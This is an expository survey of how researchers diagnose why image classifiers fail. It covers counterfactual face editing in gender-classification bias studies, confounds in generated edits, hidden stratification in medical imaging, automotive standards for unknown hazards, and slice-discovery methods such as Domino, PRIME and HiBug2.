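In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues changed hair length using StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. Small changes to the numbers produce small changes to the face, so the team had to find a direction to move the numbers that would lengthen the hair and leave the rest alone.

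They generated 5,000 random faces, had people rate each face's attributes, and fitted a linear model that predicts each attribute from the numbers. The model for hair length gives a direction n_hair, and the model for gender gives n_gender. Moving along n_hair also changed the apparent gender, because the two directions overlap. For two directions of length 1, subtracting the overlap gives

v = n_hair − (n_hair · n_gender) n_gender

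A step along v changes the predicted hair length but not the predicted gender. The team did the same for all the attributes they had rated.

Each set of matched faces, called a transect, had eight versions of one face, combining light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. The team made 1,000 sets and had five people rate every image for each attribute. They also used these ratings as the correct gender labels, since a generated person has no gender apart from how people see the face. After removing unrealistic or ambiguous faces and those of children and teenagers, they had 5,335 images.

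They tested two ResNet-50 classifiers of their own. On a copy of the parliamentary portraits, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the matched faces, both failed more often on women than on men, especially on women with short hair, but skin tone made no consistent difference. To separate the effects, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts wrong answers from 17 attribute values. Gender, hair length, age, facial hair and makeup had clear effects, while skin tone had a negligible one.

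Several weaknesses could have hidden an effect of skin tone. When the team turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, the generator tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. A classifier that uses earrings as a clue would do unusually well on dark-skinned women, the group in dispute. StyleGAN2 was also trained mostly on white faces, so a generated face with dark skin may lack other features that are common among African women. Finally, if the raters saw a short-haired "woman" as a man, the face was labelled a man, and a classifier that made the same mistake was scored as correct. The labels in *Gender Shades* also drew on names and titles.

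Longer hair on men often came with a beard, which may be why long-haired men weren't misclassified more often. The regression can adjust for beards because people rated them. But changing a face from male to female is supposed to change beards and makeup, so adjusting for them removes part of gender's effect.

### What the studies disagree about

Muthukumar and colleagues say hair length isn't the driver of the gap, and Balakrishnan and colleagues say a bias about hair length can look like a bias against dark-skinned women. The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Lengthening a woman's hair can make a classifier more accurate even if a gap would remain with all hair hidden. The failure rates for short and long hair suggest that hair length contributes to the gap but something else contributes more.

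Changing only the hair in the original portraits and resubmitting them to the same classifier would settle the question for a commercial system, but neither team ran this test.

The agreement about skin tone didn't last. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) describes an experiment in which a newer generator lightened or darkened the skin in 30,000 celebrity portraits. The table gives the share of faces whose gender each system got wrong.

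| System | Women: lighter / unchanged / darker | Men: lighter / unchanged / darker |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.2% / 0.3% / 1.2% | 9.3% / 5.2% / 2.3% |
| Microsoft | 0.1% / 0.2% / 0.9% | 7.4% / 4.2% / 2.3% |
| Clarifai | 4.0% / 4.7% / 7.0% | 19.9% / 14.1% / 7.8% |
| FairFace | 0.2% / 0.5% / 1.8% | 12.4% / 7.1% / 3.4% |

Lightening the skin shifted every system's predictions towards "female", and darkening it shifted them towards "male". Making the skin redder or yellower with the same generator changed the failure rates by at most 1.4 points, so editing the pictures doesn't by itself explain the effect. Muthukumar and colleagues also measured a small shift towards "female" after lightening skin.

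An effect of this kind is easy to miss in a regression on errors, because a single weight for skin colour averages over both sexes. Darker skin makes Amazon's system worse on women and better on men, and its failure rate on all faces together barely changes, from 2.1% to 1.7%. But Balakrishnan and colleagues also compared light and dark skin among women alone and saw no consistent difference.

Skin tone still can't explain the results of *Gender Shades*. Darkening the skin raised women's failure rates by at most 2.3 points, but in *Gender Shades* the rates for darker-skinned women were 19 to 29 points higher than for lighter-skinned women. And if darker skin only pushed answers towards "male", darker-skinned men should be easy to classify, but Microsoft's and IBM's systems did worse on them than on lighter-skinned men. The best reading of all four studies is that skin tone has a small effect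 of its own, hair length has a larger one, and much of the gap comes from other facial features that none of the studies isolated.

### Which decisions need the cause

IBM's system misclassified about a third of the darker-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits as men. The disparity is just as real for these women if their hair, rather than their skin tone, caused the errors.

Failure rates are enough for some decisions. A buyer can reject the system, a regulator can restrict it, and an operator can have a person check its answers. Similarly, a car that slows down in fog avoids many accidents even if the real problem is a dirty lens, as long as dirt and fog keep occurring together.

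When an attribute and the cause it accompanies stop occurring together, the failure rates for that attribute change. By Muthukumar and colleagues' figures, the classifier would fail on about 20% of darker-skinned women in a population with the politicians' hairstyles, but on only 8% if all of them had long hair. Failure rates measured in one population may therefore poorly predict those in another.

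Choosing a repair requires knowing the cause. A reader of *Gender Shades* might add photographs of dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, as well as more children and teenagers. If short hair causes the errors, adding dark-skinned celebrities with long hair will do little. Adding a representative sample of dark-skinned women might work well despite the wrong diagnosis, because many of them would have short hair.

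A system can also need separate repairs for different kinds of error. Face recognition systems compare two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. They tend to be less accurate for women, whose hair covers more of the face on average. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) hid the outer parts of all the faces and paired each photograph of a woman with one of a man in which nearly the same area of face was visible. Women's higher rate of missed matches disappeared in two collections of police photographs and shrank in a collection of photographs of Asian celebrities. But the systems still confused two different women more often than two different men, which the team attributes to women's faces being more alike.

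This design needs no generator, and the remaining difference can't be due to how much of the face is visible. The difference could still be due to something that Albiero and colleagues didn't match. The men selected may also be unusual, since the design used 4,730 of the 35,276 available photographs of white men.

Removing an attribute's direct effect may also leave the disparity in place. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, trained classifiers to recognise blond hair and to give the same answer when an image editor changed a person's apparent sex. An ordinary classifier changed its answer on 10.3% of the edited pairs, and the best of the specially trained ones on 2.5%. Yet among people with the same true hair colour, the gap between men and women in how often they got a given answer rose from 47 to 51 percentage points.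 This is probably because the edits changed features such as beards and jawlines but not hair length. A classifier can ignore the edited features and still treat men and women differently because it uses hair length.

### Why editing an image is an imperfect experiment

Changing an attribute in an image shows that attribute's effect only if nothing else changes with it. Image generators tend to reproduce combinations of attributes that occur together in their training photographs. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an editor that put dark patches on some women's chins when asked to make them older, because older men in its training photographs more often had beards. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), edits to a smile, eye colour or hair often alter the clothing,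 background or lighting as well.

The usual way of making an edit stronger adds to the problem. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many steps. At each step it estimates the noise twice, once with a description c of the desired image and once without, and combines the estimates:

ε = ε(without c) + ω × [ε(with c) − ε(without c)]

A weight ω above 1 exaggerates the effect of every attribute in the description, including those the edit leaves unchanged. If an edit adds a smile to the description of a young woman, a higher ω exaggerates her youth and femininity along with the smile. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, found that strong edits of a smile could also age the face or add glasses. In mammograms, changing breast density added circular skin markers.

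To change one attribute without shifting the others, Xia and colleagues give it a high weight and the rest a low one. They measured how much more easily a separate classifier could recognise each attribute after the change. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, three existing methods shifted the other attributes by 5.7 to 10.7 points. The new method shifted them by 0.6 points, while recognition of the patient's sex improved by 7.6 points. The method can hold back only the attributes on the researchers' list, so it offers no specific protection against unintended changes to unlisted ones, such as earrings.

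Recent general-purpose editors have similar faults. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three editors, including FLUX.2, 84 portraits and 20 edit requests, such as showing the person as a cleaner or in a wheelchair. None of the requests mentioned skin colour. According to two vision-language models, 62–71% of the edited portraits had lighter skin than the originals. The share was 72–75% for Black and Indian people and 44% for white people. Anyone who used these editors to test whether a uniform confuses a gender classifier would therefore also be testing the effect of lighter skin, more often for some groups than for others.

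These percentages are probably too high. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin, the models gave the three editors average scores of 3.46 to 3.64 on a sample of 500 images. People who rated the same images gave averages of 3.18 to 3.22, about a third as far from 3. But the change also differed by race in their ratings.

Even when an edit changes only one attribute, a model's output can change because the image was edited rather than because of that attribute. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) changed the lightness of skin in portraits and tested programs that score how attractive an image is. These programs aren't classifiers, but the test method is the same. On 54 generated faces, one widely used scorer gave much higher scores to darker skin. On 210 real faces, the preference reversed and was less than a sixth as large, and the scorer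 mainly gave lower scores to any change from the original, lighter or darker. A placebo test changed the lightness of everything except the skin. The drop in score was about 0.8 times as large as for the skin edits, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the placebo test and the real faces, the result would have looked like a preference for a particular skin tone.

Checking edited images by eye catches only some of these faults. Jung and colleagues had five people inspect the pairs in which the editor had changed a person's sex, and kept only 230 of 720 pairs from one collection and 144 of 632 from another. The editor also tended to remove makeup. Rejecting every such pair would have left too few images, so the team allowed makeup to change, and some pairs therefore test sex and makeup together. A second group checked the remaining pairs for changes in blond hair, grey hair and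 smiling only, and found that these three attributes had stayed the same in 94–96% of the pairs. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the earrings only after they had finished collecting ratings.

Software can help detect edits that change the wrong part of an image. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that outlines the object to be edited, such as seagulls to be replaced by pigeons, and measures how much of the change falls inside the outline. This would reveal an altered background. It would be less useful when an edit meant to lengthen hair also adds a beard, if the outline covers the whole head.

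### Testing the test on known answers

A stricter check is to run the whole experiment on classifiers whose causes of failure or success are known. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) did this for skin cancer classifiers in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained a generator with seven controls, one for each feature on a dermatologists' checklist, such as pigmentation or visible blood vessels. A separate network then measured what each control changed. The pigmentation control increased pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it increased another feature, a bluish haze called a veil, by 7.2.

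The team trained test classifiers to detect a single feature and checked whether the generator's controls identified it. The test for the veil failed at first because of a confounder in the test classifier's training data. Because veils are rare, the training images labelled high and low for veil differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in that feature, but by 1.22 in blood vessels. The classifier had largely learned to detect blood vessels, and the controls correctly showed this.

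Rahman and colleagues then matched the training images so that they differed in one feature and hardly at all in the other six. With the matched images, the method identified the right feature in all 16 test classifiers, which covered four features. It was also right for 12 more classifiers whose labels came from a different network, though these covered only three features.

They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which contained no information about cancer. Even so, 13% of the tests on these classifiers showed a statistically significant increase, and four of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation detectors. A significant response to an edit is therefore weak evidence unless it clearly exceeds the response of a classifier that has learned nothing relevant.

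Real melanoma classifiers passed that comparison for pigmentation. Turning up the pigmentation control raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection and all six trained on another. The response was about four times as large as with shuffled labels, relative to the normal spread of each classifier's scores. The veil changed at the same time, but that seems to explain only 3–18% of the response. Changes in colour explain a good deal more.

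For blood vessels, the unwanted changes instead hid part of the attribute's effect. Turning up that control hardly changed the melanoma score on average, as if the classifiers ignored blood vessels, but it also reduced other features that raise the score. When the team estimated the contributions separately, the change in blood vessels raised the score in all six of the classifiers they first examined, and the other changes cancelled part of that increase. The estimate is uncertain because the measured changes explain only 10–29% of the variation in the classifiers' responses.

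## Causes that are missing from the list

Matched faces and edited images can test only attributes that someone has thought of. Balakrishnan and colleagues could adjust for beards, which people had rated, but not for earrings. An attribute model may entirely omit a cause that nobody recorded, called an unmodelled cause, even when it fits every failure rate in the table.

### How a cause escapes

Suppose a classifier has trouble with dogs behind fences, and the list of attributes includes weather but not fences. One in ten pictures shows a fence, whether the weather is clear or foggy. A fence raises the failure rate by 60 percentage points, and fog raises it by 10.

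| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| No fence | 18 of 900 (2%) | 108 of 900 (12%) |
| Fence | 62 of 100 (62%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| All pictures | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

The attribute model uses only the bottom row, which it fits perfectly with a constant of 8% plus 10 points for fog. Six of the 8 points in the constant come from fences, but they look like the general difficulty of the task. Fences cause 120 failures and fog causes 100, so the model omits the larger cause. Adding more attributes, such as colour and viewpoint, wouldn't reveal the effect of fences as long as they were equally common in every subgroup and always added 60 points.

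Now suppose that fences appear in 30% of city pictures and 5% of all others, and that the city itself makes no difference. In clear weather the classifier fails on 20% of the city pictures (2 + 0.3 × 60) and 5% of the others. The model again fits perfectly, but it attributes to the city a 15-point difference caused by the fences, just as the effect of the dirty lens was attributed to fog.

A hidden cause can also be tied to the label. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* (2026) describes a collection of eye photographs from several sources. Every image of diabetic retinopathy came from a source with images 1,024 pixels wide, and all images of the six other classes came from sources with images 512 pixels wide. Width alone was enough to correctly separate diabetic retinopathy from the other classes for 11,221 of 11,223 images. If a classifier had high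 accuracy on diabetic retinopathy in these data, we couldn't tell whether the disease or the source was easy to recognise.

A cause may also occur in only one combination of attributes. Suppose dogs wear reflective coats only in pictures of black dogs seen from the rear in the city on rainy nights, and the classifier is right on 30% of those pictures. These pictures make up one of the 1,032 subgroups in the dog experiment, so the failure lowers the average accuracy over all subgroups by less than a tenth of a point. It doesn't change any other row of the testers' table, so they would miss it if they never tested that subgroup.

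Le Coz and colleagues concede that their search might miss a subgroup like this one, because it is difficult for "completely different reasons" than the others. The Lasso model would predict this subgroup's accuracy from the weights for black, rear view, city, rain and night, which it learned from pictures without reflective coats. The prediction might be 93%, so the search would test hundreds of other subgroups first. Choosing 413 subgroups at random would include this one 40% of the time.

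A search that also favoured uncertain predictions might not do much better. A model that measures similarity by attributes would probably assign low uncertainty to a subgroup whose neighbours have all been tested. Even if the search did test the subgroup, the result would hardly change the model, because hundreds of other results also determine those five weights.

The dog experiment seems to have had no subgroup this isolated, since the search found all of the worst 103 before it was half finished. But the team could check this only because it had already measured all 1,032 subgroups.

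### What a good fit leaves open

The failure rate of a subgroup z is an average over everything that varies within it:

failure rate of z = Σ P(h | z) × P(failure | z, h)

h stands for a hidden condition, such as a fence or no fence. P(h | z) is how common that condition is in the subgroup, and P(failure | z, h) is how often the classifier fails when it is present. A table of failure rates contains only P(failure | z), the overall rate for the subgroup. A rate of 18% in fog could come from the fences above, from every foggy picture being equally risky, or from the classifier failing on 90% of one fifth of the pictures and on none of the rest. Testing more pictures would make the 18% more precise, but it would not help us determine which of these explanations is true.

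A good fit to subgroup failure rates can show that the listed attributes are enough to reproduce those rates under the mix of hidden conditions in the test, but it is not evidence that the list is complete.

The list doesn't have to be complete when the operating conditions are fixed and well sampled. The rates of 8% and 18% already include the effect of the fences, and a fresh sample from the same roads can confirm them. Nobody has a full account of why a classifier fails, so requiring one would rule out every system.

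The reply fails when the mix of hidden causes changes. If the car moves to a town where fences appear in 40% of pictures, the failure rate rises to 26% in clear weather and 36% in fog. The weather and the classifier are the same as before, so the attribute model predicts no change. Software that looks for unusual images may not detect the change either, because each picture of a dog behind a fence is as ordinary as before. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites monitoring research that found this problem in medical imaging, where a harmful change in the mix of patients can escape detectors that check images one at a time.

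### Hidden stratification in medical images

The best-known documented case concerns collapsed lungs. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its score for pneumothorax, or air around the lung, was an AUC of 0.87. (The AUC is the chance that the network gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.)

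A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat pneumothorax. The team then labelled the drains in the test images. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% when there wasn't.

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem. A hospital would want the network mainly for untreated cases, which are the dangerous ones. If cases with and without drains are compared with the same healthy images, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by how common each group is. With drains in only 10% of cases, it would be about 0.79 (0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.77). The same formula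 gives 0.91 for the test itself, not the published 0.87, so the team must have made the comparison somewhat differently.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unrecognised subsets hidden stratification, and found them in two other collections. A network trained to detect hip fractures found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in its test set, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones (through the neck of the thigh bone). These percentages imply about 12 missed fractures in total, 7 of them cervical. The difference is statistically significant, though its size depends on a handful of images.

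The other collection contains X-rays of arms and hands labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease. The labels probably caused part of this gap, because only 60% of the images with degenerative disease were labelled abnormal.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden groups directly with recorded attributes. The researchers trained a network to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other diseases. None of the attributes revealed a group with accuracy below 60%. Automatically grouping similar images did, although accuracy was around 90% in most groups. Among photographs of skin lesions, the same method found a group of 738 images, only 17 of them malignant, on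 which the classifier was right 5% of the time.

The 5% is less surprising because the method grouped images partly by the classifier's own answers. Only 17 of the 738 lesions in the group (2.3%) were malignant, so at 5% accuracy almost all of them must be benign lesions that the classifier called malignant. When malignant lesions are rare, any method that collects the images a classifier calls malignant will find low accuracy. A group defined by age or sex also includes images the classifier called benign, so the comparison exaggerates how much the recorded attributes missed.

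The team's test with planted marks is better evidence. Bissoto and colleagues added two marks to chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, and made each more common on training images with the disease. In the strongest version, each mark appeared on 80% of the diseased images and 20% of the others. The test images had no such link, so a network that relied on the marks would fail on some combinations of mark and disease. The team treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. Comparing images with and without lines revealed some of the loss in accuracy but missed the much larger gaps due to the tag. Automatic grouping, which had no information about either mark, found groups whose accuracies matched those gaps.

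Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, looked for causes that people would have trouble seeing. They measured how much of each X-ray is coarse shading and how much is fine detail, which depends on things like sharpness and sensor noise, and grouped images with similar profiles. Their networks were trained on images from one American hospital. On images from another source, the AUC for fluid around the lungs was between 0.82 and 0.86 for every group defined by age, sex or view, but 0.645 for the worst group defined by profile.

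That worst group's score matches the one Halimi and colleagues report for their leftovers, which they made by merging all clusters with fewer than ten images. These images are unlike most others but needn't resemble one another, so there may be no single missing attribute to name. The leftovers scored below the overall result in seven of nine comparisons on unfamiliar sources and above it in two. On new images from the training hospital, they did about as well as the rest.

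### Tests for a missing attribute

If the recorded attributes were the whole story, failures within a subgroup would be scattered at random. Suppose ten cameras each take 100 foggy pictures, and the classifier fails on 180 of the 1,000. By chance alone, the number of failures per camera would have a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.18 × 0.82) ≈ 3.8

so nearly all cameras would have between 10 and 26. If two cameras have 62 failures each and the other eight have 7 each, the overall rate is still 18%, but something about those two cameras matters that the weather doesn't capture.

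This test needs something to sort the pictures by, such as camera, date or appearance, because the 180 failures by themselves would look the same whether fences or chance caused them. Sorting by camera would reveal nothing if every camera had the same share of pictures with fences. Related pictures can also cause a false alarm, because 20 video frames of one dog behind one fence are closer to a single observation than to 20.

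The comparison with chance also has to be made within a subgroup. Halimi and colleagues compared their groups with random ones of the same sizes and proportions of disease, and found that scores varied more between the real groups, sometimes nearly twice as much. But the images were pooled from four sources, and the networks did much better on some sources than on others. Some of the extra variation could reflect the source, which is a recorded attribute.

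Searching for the worst group can also exaggerate its failure rate. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A search that returns only the other 10% would suggest that the classifier always fails on such pictures. The remedy is to define the group on one set of images and measure its failure rate on another, as Bissoto and colleagues did.

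A predictor that reads the pixels can also test whether the attributes leave something out. An attribute model gives every foggy picture the same 18% chance of failure, so it explains none of the variance in errors among them. Suppose the pixel predictor, trained on other images, flags 100 of the 1,000 foggy pictures, and the classifier fails on 72 of those and on 108 of the other 900. The flag then explains about 22% of that variance, so the pictures must contain information about failure that the attributes lack.

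The missing information may not be a new attribute, though. The predictor could be separating thick fog from thin, correcting wrong weather tags, or recognising pictures that annotators tend to mislabel. If it does no better than the attribute model, the list could still be incomplete, because the predictor may be too weak, may have had too few failures to learn from, or may have been trained on images where the missing cause is absent.

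The choice of image features also matters. Halimi and colleagues argue that a network's internal features often suppress the irregularities that make it fail, because training teaches it to ignore irrelevant variation. This can't be entirely true of the features a classifier uses to compute its answer, since anything that changes the answer must change them. But the features of a misread image may resemble those of ordinary images of the wrong class, so the image doesn't stand out.

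The most direct test is whether the rates hold on new data. In the town with more fences, the attribute model predicts 36 failures in 200 foggy pictures, with a standard deviation of about 5, but the classifier would fail on about 72. A gap that large means something has changed, but it could be a hidden cause, the labelling or the accuracy of the weather tags.

New data from the old location are a much weaker test. Fences would be as common as before, so the rates would stay the same and the cause would stay hidden. Halimi and colleagues' leftovers likewise stood out on images from other sources but not on those from the training hospital. Even in a new location, two changes can cancel out, for example if fences are more common there and another hidden cause is rarer.

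Better record-keeping solves only part of the problem. Li and colleagues estimate missing details such as age and image quality from the image itself, using a small set with known values to correct the estimates. This fills in missing values for attributes already on the list but doesn't add attributes that nobody thought of. Plumb and colleagues point out more generally that records help find errors only if the developers anticipated the relevant kinds of error. They add that nobody can list and check every meaningful group in a collection of real photographs.

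### Unknown hazards on the road

Carmakers face the same problem. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken but its design or abilities fall short. In one example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The standard calls the circumstances that set off such behaviour triggering conditions, and notes that the underlying weakness can be known or unknown at any point in the system's life.

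Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that the standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. An unlisted cause, such as a fence, would make a scenario unknown, and so would an untested combination of listed conditions.

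Combining listed conditions can uncover only the second kind. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), a guidance document from the French transport ministry, describes how experts combine driving environments, manoeuvres and events that lead to collisions to generate scenarios, mainly so that fewer remain unknown. But if none of the descriptions mentions fences, no combination of them will either. Becker, writing about the standard's 2019 predecessor, lists methods that depend less on such descriptions, including long-term vehicle tests and random inputs. ISO also points out that a scene can be described completely only in simulation, because on a real road every sensor gives a partial and sometimes wrong picture.

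The standard therefore doesn't require a complete list of causes. It has a separate clause on evaluating the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, and it suggests targets such as an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the goal as making it sufficiently unlikely that a car will meet further unknown and unsafe scenarios.

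An endurance run counts a car's failures whatever their cause, but it takes a lot of driving. If a car has one hazardous failure per n kilometres on average, its chance of driving 3n kilometres without any is about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that a car has less than one hazardous failure per million kilometres, it would have to drive 3 million kilometres without one.

The result also applies only to roads with a similar mix of conditions, including the hidden ones. Three million kilometres on motorways would provide little evidence about how the system performs in a town full of fences. The 2022 edition added a clause on the period after customers start using the system. Monitoring in that period samples the conditions of actual use, but it finds a hazard only after a car has encountered it on the road.

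## Searching for failures without a fixed list

Testing can show how often an image classifier fails, but someone still has to work out what the failures have in common. Slice discovery automates part of this work by searching the test images for groups of similar images with many errors, without a list of attributes fixed in advance. Some methods group the images and then describe each group in words. Others tag every image and then search for combinations of tags on which the classifier does badly.

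### Grouping first

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, presented a method of that name that groups images in three steps.

1. CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Images with similar content tend to get similar numbers.
2. A statistical model sorts the images into groups, using the embedding, the correct label and the classifier's answer.
3. CLIP can also embed text, so Domino compares each group's average embedding with a large stock of phrases and picks the closest as the description.

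In the second step, each group gets a score for each image, and the image most likely belongs to the group with the highest score:

score = P(group) × P(embedding | group) × [P(label | group) × P(answer | group)]^γ

The number γ sets how much the label and the answer count compared with the image's appearance. Suppose the model has formed two equally large groups, dogs in gardens and dogs behind fences. The classifier answers "not dog" for 5% of the garden group and 70% of the fence group. Two more dog pictures have the same embedding, which is twice as likely in the garden group. The classifier gets one of them right and the other wrong. These are the scores with γ = 1, leaving out factors that are equal for both groups.

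| Classifier's answer | Garden group | Fence group | Most likely group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not dog" (wrong) | 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 | 1 × 0.70 = 0.70 | Fence (88%) |
| "Dog" (right) | 2 × 0.95 = 1.90 | 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 | Garden (86%) |

Two pictures with the same CLIP embedding end up in different Domino groups because the classifier got one right and the other wrong. This helps Domino collect errors, but it also means the failure rate within a group can be misleading.

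Plumb and colleagues designed a simpler method, PlaneSpot. It takes all the images of one class and uses the tested classifier's features instead of CLIP's. It compresses these features to two numbers per image, adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third, and looks for clusters. It ranks the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors. A cluster with 40 errors in 100 images scores 16, about the same as one with 18 errors in 20 images. PlaneSpot doesn't produce descriptions, so a person has to look at each cluster and work out what its images share.

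### Tagging first

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, reversed the order. A tagging model lists what it sees in each image, such as "snow", "grass" or "black", and PRIME discards the rare tags, which leaves about 100 per class. It then tries every combination of up to four tags and reports a combination if it meets three conditions:

- at least 30 images have all the tags
- accuracy on those images is at least 30 percentage points below the average for the class
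- removing any one tag gives an easier group, by at least 10 points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four

(These are the settings for one collection of 88,400 animal photographs in 17 classes, where PRIME found 132 weak combinations in under five minutes.)

The third condition keeps irrelevant words out of the descriptions. For example, the classifier recognised 86% of all apes but only 42% of those tagged "hang", "branch" and "black". On images that PRIME had not used in its search, accuracy was 41% with all three tags, 55–56% with any two and 69–73% with any one. The weakness therefore also appeared on new images, and no single tag accounts for it.

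The check on unseen images matters because a search this large can turn up a few groups that have low accuracy only by chance. With 100 tags, there are about 4.1 million combinations of up to four. If a combination has 30 ape pictures and is no harder than average, its accuracy has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of falling 30 points below the average. Most combinations have far fewer images than that and drop out of the search.

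*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to choose the attributes as well as assign them. The model compares pairs of images from the collection and lists their differences. It also suggests features that might make two classes hard to tell apart. The prompts cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, because earlier methods had mostly described the object.

HiBug2 also speeds up the search by skipping combinations of attributes that match too few images. If only eight bear images show snow, no combination that includes snow can match more than eight of them, so the search can skip all those combinations. With four attributes per combination, this and a few other shortcuts made the search about 510 times as fast as trying every combination.

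Chen and colleagues tested three classifiers on five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, using combinations of three attributes. They found 1,086 weak groups for a ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model trained on images and text. One of the ResNet18's weak groups was white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which it confused with polar bears.

These counts are a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the classifiers have. An image with 20 tags belongs to 1,140 different groups of three, so a few misclassified images can make hundreds of groups look weak. The criteria are also loose, since a group needs only ten images and an accuracy 20 points below the overall accuracy. The ResNet18 classified 78% of its test images correctly, so a group of ten images no harder than the rest would meet these criteria by chance about 5% of the time.

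Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT sometimes assigns the wrong tag, but argue that a few such mistakes hardly change a group's average. This is true of common attributes, but for a rare one, such as the rain in the earlier example, wrong tags can outnumber right ones and hide most of the difference.

### What each order cannot express

Grouping images by embedding works only if images that share an attribute lie close together, and often they don't. Rezaei and colleagues measured CLIP distances between CelebA photographs and found that two photographs sharing at least five of the 40 labelled attributes were further apart than a random pair 34% of the time. A cluster therefore tends to include images without the attribute that causes the errors and leave out images that have it.

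A mixed cluster is hard to describe. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic descriptions included "a photo of setup by banana". Even a sensible phrase may describe what most of the images show rather than what makes them difficult to classify.

Tags give clear descriptions, but a set of tags can't express how things relate to one another. The tag "white" on a photograph of a fox may refer to the fox or to something behind it. The tags "dog" and "fence" fit a dog in front of a fence as well as one behind it. Suppose the classifier fails on 62% of dogs behind fences and 2% of dogs in front of them, and the two are equally common. The group "dog, fence" then has a failure rate of 32%. The search may notice this group, but its failure rate is only about half that of dogs behind fences, and its description doesn't tell an engineer which pictures are the problem.

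Each order also depends on what a second model can detect. A tagging model trained on everyday photographs may have no tag for a medical sign, and CLIP may barely detect a difference in sensor noise.

Searching the test images can't reveal a cause of failure that doesn't appear in them. HiBug2 tries to get around this by predicting weak groups, either by swapping one tag of a known weak group for a similar tag or by asking GPT which combinations of tags should be difficult. For the bears, the ResNet18's performance was 7.6% lower than usual on the groups from tag swaps and 18.4% lower on the groups GPT suggested. The predictions lead to harder images, but the average predicted group would not meet HiBug2's 20-point criterion for a weak group.

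### Finding errors that researchers planted

Researchers can measure how many errors a method misses only if they already know the classifier's errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case the classifier did badly on a known group because the group was rare in training, broke a correlation the classifier had learned, or had many wrong training labels. Their method, Domino, identified the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It also produced the group's exact name in 35% of cases.

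These classifiers may have had other weaknesses, so a group that doesn't match the planted one may still be a real failure. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem with SpotCheck (2022), in which a classifier decides whether a computer-drawn picture of simple shapes contains a square. To plant an error, they mislabelled every training picture with a certain combination of features, such as a square together with a striped circle on a grey background. The trained classifier was wrong on nearly all such pictures and right on 99% of the others, so the team knew all of its systematic errors.

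The team trained 100 classifiers with one to three planted errors each and let each method return up to ten groups of images. A group counted towards a planted error if at least 80% of the group's images belonged to that error. A method counted as finding an error if such groups together covered at least 80% of that error's images.

The team repeated the test on real photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The classifiers had to detect animals, and the planted errors were groups such as zebras or elephants with people. Because this test is harder, the team lowered both limits to 50%. Suppose a planted error has 70 images, and a method returns a group of 60 that includes 40 of them. Those 40 images make up 67% of the group and 57% of the error, so the method fails under the earlier limits but passes under the new ones.

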